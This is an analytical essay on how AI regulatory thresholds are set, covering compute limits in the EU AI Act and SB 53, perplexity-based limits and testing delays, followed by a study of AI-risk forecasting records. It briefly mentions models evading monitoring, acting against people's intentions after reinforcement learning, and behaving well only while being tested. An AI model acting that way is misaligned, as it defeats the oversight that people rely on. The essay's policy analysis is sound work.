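An AI model's score on a capability index has no consequences until somebody attaches a rule to a particular value. Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on a simpler quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, and Dario Amodei proposed waiting periods measured in days.

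A threshold can legitimately be either derived or conventional. People derive a threshold by measuring how risk changes with some quantity, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and reading off the matching value. A conventional threshold is a convenient value chosen because the rule needed one, like a voting age of 18. That rule works even though nobody thinks people acquire political judgement on the day they turn 18. When people present a conventional threshold as a derived one, the public believes that danger begins at the threshold, and critics who find that it doesn't may dismiss the whole rule.

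### How an airliner gets its number

Under European guidance for large airliners, any single system failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability below about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The guidance explains the arithmetic. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally:

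10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure of 100 possible failures is a convention, and the guidance calls it arbitrary. Assuming 300 instead would make the limit for each failure three times stricter. But the other two numbers come from accident records, so anyone who doubts the result knows to question the 100. No comparable records link the amount of computation behind an AI model to deaths.

### Two lines for training

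European legislators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission explained at the time that the threshold captured the most advanced models, meaning GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In effect, legislators set the threshold just below the models that already worried them.

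Two months earlier, President Biden's executive order on AI had set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had reached. Developers of models above it had to report their safety tests to the government. The number was meant as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could work out better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later that year California adopted the same number in SB 53, a law on transparency and incident reporting. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. The law includes no calculation connecting 10²⁶ operations to the probability of such an incident.

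The European and American thresholds differ tenfold but are compatible as conventions, because the Europeans wanted to cover the best existing models and the Americans wanted to cover the next generation. If both thresholds had been derived from risk, a tenfold difference would mean that somebody had made a large mistake.

The two laws also differ a little in what they count. Both include pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and later fine-tuning. California's also names reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The European text names the generation of synthetic training data. A common estimate for pretraining is

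operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European line and below the Californian one.

Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and forecast that about 10 would be above 10²⁶ by 2026. Both figures depend on outside estimates, because most developers keep their training computation secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that such estimates had been too high for his company. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's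 Shortform* (2026) points out that these totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter there added that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

### A filter with growing holes

McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from models released up to 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer in October 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 by using about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year.

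Computation at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly 100 times as much computation as it would if it wrote 1,000. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had offered little scientific support for their numbers. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but by the formula above it took only about five times as much computation to train, because Llama learned from more text. The example still supports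 her argument, since the better model used less computation. She suggested thresholds that move with the field and an index that includes other signs of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They think training compute should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. It is useful for identifying models because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is cheap to calculate, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a threshold spares small companies that could never afford a large training run.

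Much of Hooker's critique is compatible with this. If a first filter catches a harmless model, a closer look can clear it. A dangerous model that the filter misses is a worse problem, because nobody looks at it again. McCandlish's disclosure is evidence of such misses, and he said that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had fallen outside regulation for this reason. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 27 months of better algorithms, so lawmakers would soon have to lower it again.

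### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually occurred probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln of these probabilities:

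(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so the model did as well as if it had spread its probability evenly over four options each time. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss. It is the logarithmic score for forecasters applied to text, and lower is again better.

On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

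A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy based on this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

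Nobody can yet derive such a limit from the perplexity curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The mathematics results began at 0.76, but this was known only afterwards, and the window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast. Altman and Brockman have a better idea for the first threshold, which is to make it depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That could be tested, but then the monitoring test would determine whether to go ahead, and perplexity would only be used to decide when to run it.

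The measurements also have problems. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI scored its models on computer code, so the values don't carry over to other text. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes it hard to compare developers. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

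### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists Kaplan's figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

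| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit requires an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and Kaplan concludes that loss gives only a lower bound.

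His second objection is that developers could easily cheat by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's footnote in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica, describing Anthropic's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), notes that companies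 could also use the time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit loosened.

Kaplan's table shows that capability could still rise under a limit on loss, but its four models are too few to estimate by how much. Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. The rate at fixed perplexity was therefore 52 percent of the overall rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. This implies that a limit on perplexity would cut the pace by about half at most, and probably by less, since companies would put more effort into other kinds of training. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to the leading labs' closed models. The estimate hardly changed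 when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's choice of test data.

A derived threshold needs this kind of evidence, because it connects the limit to an effect. The evidence also makes Kaplan's first objection less decisive. A limit that cuts the pace of progress by even a third may be worth having if the aim is to slow progress, though o3 is a good counterexample if the aim is to keep the most capable models from being built.

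Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the labs. A threshold on the capability score would also be set by convention, since the units of such an index are arbitrary. The monitoring test is more promising because it measures something people fear, and its failure rate can be interpreted directly.

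### Fourteen days, or ninety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. For legislation, he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He describes the 14 days as an experiment. Neither length looks calculated, and both are round calendar periods, which people tend to choose when they have no data.

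A calculation is possible, though. One side of it is how much progress a wait postpones. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

w × (1 − 1/s)

The other consideration is how likely testers are to find a fault in that time. If a fault shows up at random about once every 30 days of testing, the chance of seeing it at least once in w days is 1 − e^(−w/30).

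| Wait | Setback if research is 1.2 times as fast | Setback if research is twice as fast | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.8 days | 2.5 days | 15% |
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days | 37% |
| 42 days | 7 days | 21 days | 75% |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 86% |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 95% |

A 14-day wait would miss a fault this rare nearly two times in three, which favours the longer wait in the proposed law. If the fault showed up every two days on average, 14 days would almost certainly be enough. Anthropic could estimate the rate by checking its records for how many days into testing earlier models' faults appeared. A longer wait helps much less if a model behaves well only while people are testing it.

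Besides choosing the length of the delay, somebody has to define "much stronger", which requires a capability threshold, and decide when the delay starts. Faisal describes it as starting when training ends, but developers often continue reinforcement learning on a model they already use.

A delay in AI development can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

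### Move the line by a factor of three

A simple way to find out what a threshold depends on is to multiply and divide it by three and list what changes. Here is that test for the two training thresholds, using six well-known models. The figures for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) and xAI's Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) are Epoch AI's estimates, and the rest come from the pretraining formula.

| Threshold | Models above it |
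|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (a third of the EU's) | Falcon 180B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ (three times the EU's, about a third of California's) | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁶ (California) | Grok 4 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (three times California's) | Grok 4 |

Tripling the European threshold would exempt GPT-4, one of the models legislators meant it to cover. Dividing it by three would add Falcon 180B, which was already outdated by 2024, but would still narrowly miss DeepSeek-V3, which used 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is the base of the Chinese reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. The threshold therefore greatly affects who has to do the paperwork, but lowering it wouldn't reliably sort models by how much they worry people.

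If regulators tripled the probability that the airliner rule permits for each failure, the allowance for catastrophic system failures would rise from 1 to 3 per 10 million flight hours. This is a change in expected accidents, which the list of effects for the training computation threshold doesn't include.

The size of the shift has to suit the scale. Tripling a log-perplexity of 0.9 would be meaningless, but shifting it by 0.02 is enough for the test. Moving a limit from 0.89 to 0.91 would block GPT-4o, o1 and o3 together, although their capability scores differ by 22 points.

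### The speed-limit defence

Defenders of arbitrary thresholds can point out that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary too. Driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, yet a town with a limit is safer than one that asks drivers to use their judgement. With a clear number, drivers know whether they are complying and the police can enforce the rule. Developers and regulators need the same certainty, and if they wait for a threshold derived from evidence, there could be no rule while the models improve.

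This is a good argument for having a line, but a speed limit has more evidence behind it than a compute threshold. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that an American pedestrian hit by a car has an average risk of death of about 10 percent at 23 miles an hour, 25 percent at 32 and 50 percent at 42. The choice of 30 over 32 is a convention, but a town can work out roughly what it would gain from a lower limit, while a government can't yet do the same for lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

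That makes revision more important for AI than for roads. The European Commission can change its number without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Californian label, "frontier model", describes what the number does reasonably accurately. The European label, "systemic risk", is less accurate, because 10²⁵ operations can't establish that a model poses such a risk. "Large enough to check" would describe the same models and leave the judgement about risk to the people who check them.

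## Whether forecasters' skill can be measured

A label like "large enough to check" leaves people to judge the risk, and a government then has to decide whose judgement to trust. With weather or elections, it can look at each forecaster's record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for human extinction. They think that nobody has a sound basis for an estimate and that no record of past forecasts could show whose estimate is better.

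### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar cases, as a car insurer does with drivers in the same city. How well this works depends on how similar the cases are. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing different past data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20 percent. Close matches are harder to find for political events. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Philip Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could still compare Greece's case with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Extinction by AI is far more unusual. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

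Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts from a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the curve has to be extended by seven more. If it bends very slightly downwards, the probability is at least 1,000 times lower.

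A forecaster can also derive a probability from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nuclear tests also help them work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI.

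That leaves personal judgement, where the sceptic has to trust the forecaster instead of the method. That trust would have to come from the forecaster's track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor see three problems with relying on one. Skill in one area may not transfer to another. For example, a good record on elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Long-range forecasts also take too long to resolve, and mistakes about very rare events hardly affect a forecaster's score.

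Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones. But they argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a forecaster's record on other questions is a poor one. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

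### Two replies

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. "Negligible" is a forecast too, and so is the claim that a policy suits a range of estimates, though that claim leaves the range unstated. The product manager also cited the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that there would be no invasion, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 70 percent on February 11, 13 days before the invasion began. This example supports forecasting of political events, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept works.

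Another example in the reply is more useful, partly because it contains a mistake. In it, a hypothetical person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried". Stating beliefs as numbers lets people check whether they are consistent, even when there are no outcomes to check them against.

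Several readers of the original essay objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how anyone could know that a policy would raise it. One reader also asked why policies should have to do some good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

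Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they examine only the reasons forecasts might be too high. This is a reasonable rule about who has to argue first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It also doesn't support their own claim about the effect of restrictions, which they left to a later essay.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

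Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show that a forecaster's record can't reveal exaggerated fears of rare events. Both know the true probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports every probability correctly, and so does G, except that G never reports one below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

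A footnote explains the calculation, in which ε is G's floor, here 0.01. G is wrong about only one event in 100, and only slightly. G's average logarithmic score is therefore worse by only ε²/4, or 0.000025, and its average Brier score by ε³/3, or 0.0000003. Luck has a far larger effect, since a single logarithmic score typically differs from its average by about 0.5. The number of forecasts needed to detect the gap is proportional to the square of this variation divided by the square of the gap, and so to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion. The footnote leaves out constant factors, and including them gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion forecasts.

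But the thought experiment has F and G forecasting *different* events. G may look better just because G's events were easier to predict, and nearly all of those forecasts are needed to average out that kind of luck. In a tournament, people answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on the 99 percent of questions where they agree, whatever happens, so the luck on those questions cancels exactly. The number of shared questions needed is roughly

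N ≈ 4z²/ε² for the logarithmic score

N ≈ 3z²/ε² for the Brier score

where z is 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95 percent. This gives 108,000 and 81,000. Both formulas assume that luck follows a bell curve, which isn't quite right when only a few of the rare events happen. Allowing for that raises the numbers somewhat:

| | Different questions | Shared questions | Shared questions where F and G disagree |
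|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | about 2 billion | about 140,000 | about 1,400 |
| Brier score | about 2 trillion | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |

The last column matters most in practice because an organiser can ignore every question on which the two forecasters agree and score only the others. About 1,000 to 1,400 of those would be enough to detect the overestimation, and five to seven of the events would happen.

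A weaker version of the claim is true. Most forecasters' records contain at most a few hundred resolved questions, few of them about very rare events, so an overall score based on such a record gives almost no evidence about whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks.

A simpler test is to take all the events that a forecaster put at 1 percent and count how many happened. If 1 percent is right, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none of 300 independent events happens, so a forecaster with 300 such forecasts and no hits probably overestimates such risks. Testing forecasts of one in a million the same way takes about 3 million events. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a good record wouldn't justify trusting a forecaster who puts extinction at 1 percent over one who puts it at one in a million. They are right, but a record would support the lower figure even less, because checking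 it takes 10,000 times as many events.

They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the plausible range. But the best report is the mean of the range, as they concede in another footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should say 0.5 percent. This looks high beside one in a million, but it is also the fair price for a bet, so the scoring rule has introduced no bias.

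### Four months of persuasion

The most thorough attempt to forecast extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with a team from their own group and then with a mixed team, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

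The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians. The figures for AI come from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the full report. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
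| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The medians for AI differ by a factor of eight, but the experts also disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster.

Few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Some participants have given more ordinary reasons, saying that there were too many questions, comments went unanswered for a week or more, and some people made little effort. One participant recalled answers that made an event more likely by 2030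 than by 2050, which is impossible.

The groups weren't random samples either. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The 3 percent figure comes from AI experts who were willing to spend months on the project, and they may well be more worried than their colleagues.

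The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. The best predictors gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but people can misjudge other participants without misjudging AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method will work less well next time, because participants can now look up the published medians and stay close to them.

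### How both groups did on AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
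| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. All four results depend on how fast language models improve, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they count as one, the experts gave it a probability only 2 to 4 times higher than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would put that ratio at about 65, but this would be correct only if the four results were independent.

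Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse there. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

On average, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do well on such questions by expecting nothing unusual, but that is a poor way to prepare for something unprecedented. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

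### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they included enough dated numbers for others to check. The grading compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was 72 percent when they wrote. They predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

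The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical simulation that matched the story, and at 66 percent of the pace of the mistaken curve on the published graph.

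The overall figure depended on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders preferred to average over categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their own scenario look worse.

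In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction, which was far off, and those about computing power in late 2025. They also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because they had too little data.

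The forecasters said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more. One of them later suggested that they should perhaps have left this metric out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That may be right, but people rarely question a metric's relevance when the result favours them. The estimated speedup of AI research was also far behind their forecast, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it had in the story by mid-2026, and they didn't think the leading American companies had reached the level of security the story described.

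Two of the three graders, Kokotajlo and Lifland, had co-written the scenario. They published their criteria and reported their misses, which is more than most forecasters do, but an outsider might have judged the vaguer predictions more harshly. For instance, the scenario has a fictional company leading its rivals by three to nine months, and the graders put the real lead at zero to two months without saying which company had it.

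Progress slower than the scenario doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were wrong. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, so they already expected reality to be slower than the story. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the amount by which AI is speeding up AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related metric had been among the worst in August, so a grade based on a few such estimates can change a lot in three months.

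### Grading the sceptics

The same method can be applied to people who expected slow progress. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median year for a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The result came in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasts closed. Progress was therefore more than four times as fast as the typical superforecaster expected, and two and a half to three times as fast as the typical expert did. On this question at least, the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress by much more than AI 2027 overestimated it overall.

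Forecasters have missed badly on more than one question. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the result was 50 percent.

Named sceptics have also made wrong forecasts about AI capabilities. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, not even "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them, and GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. To his credit, Caplan had named an exam, a grade and a date, so it was easy to see that he had been wrong.

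Other sceptical predictions have held up. In January 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for the year. He was right that there would be no AGI, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that AI agents would be heavily hyped but remain unreliable. However, AI 2027 also predicted unreliable agents for 2025, and its graders counted this as a success, so that prediction can't favour either side. Marcus also wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of big AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's rose by two thirds between April and October, but with that wording he can still say he wasn't wrong.

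Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were too slow as well.

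His "almost everyone" needs a qualification, because the same people can overestimate progress on one metric and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey taken at the start of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the actual score was 81 percent. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Someone who cited only one of these results could make the same forecasters look like either optimists or sceptics.

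### From benchmarks to catastrophe

These records are of limited use in deciding whom to believe about extinction. They test people's views about the speed of AI progress, which affects the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given period, but they hardly test views about the chance of catastrophe if someone does.

When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1 percent. So a superforecaster who now accepts that progress is fast has a reason to give a higher number. But 1 percent is still a third of the AI experts' unconditional median, which would presumably also rise under the same assumption. The rest of the disagreement, which a mathematics competition can't settle, is about what happens once such systems exist.

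The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero.

This is only weak evidence that no link exists. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If only 30 percent of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, too low to be significant. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

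Asking more questions won't help if the forecasters being compared give similar answers to them. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. On 45 shorter-run indicators, the most and least worried participants largely agreed. If both camps give a 30 percent chance to some event in 2027, they will have predicted it equally well whether or not it happens, and the result won't show which camp is right about extinction. Finding that out requires an event to which the two camps give clearly different probabilities because they disagree about the danger.

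## What evidence could change the number

When two camps disagree about an event, it is most useful as evidence if each camp has said beforehand what it would conclude from it. People who give a probability of catastrophe rarely do this, so critics call the number unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove it wrong. Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would refute someone who puts the chance of doom at 30 percent, since that estimate allows for AI going either well or badly.

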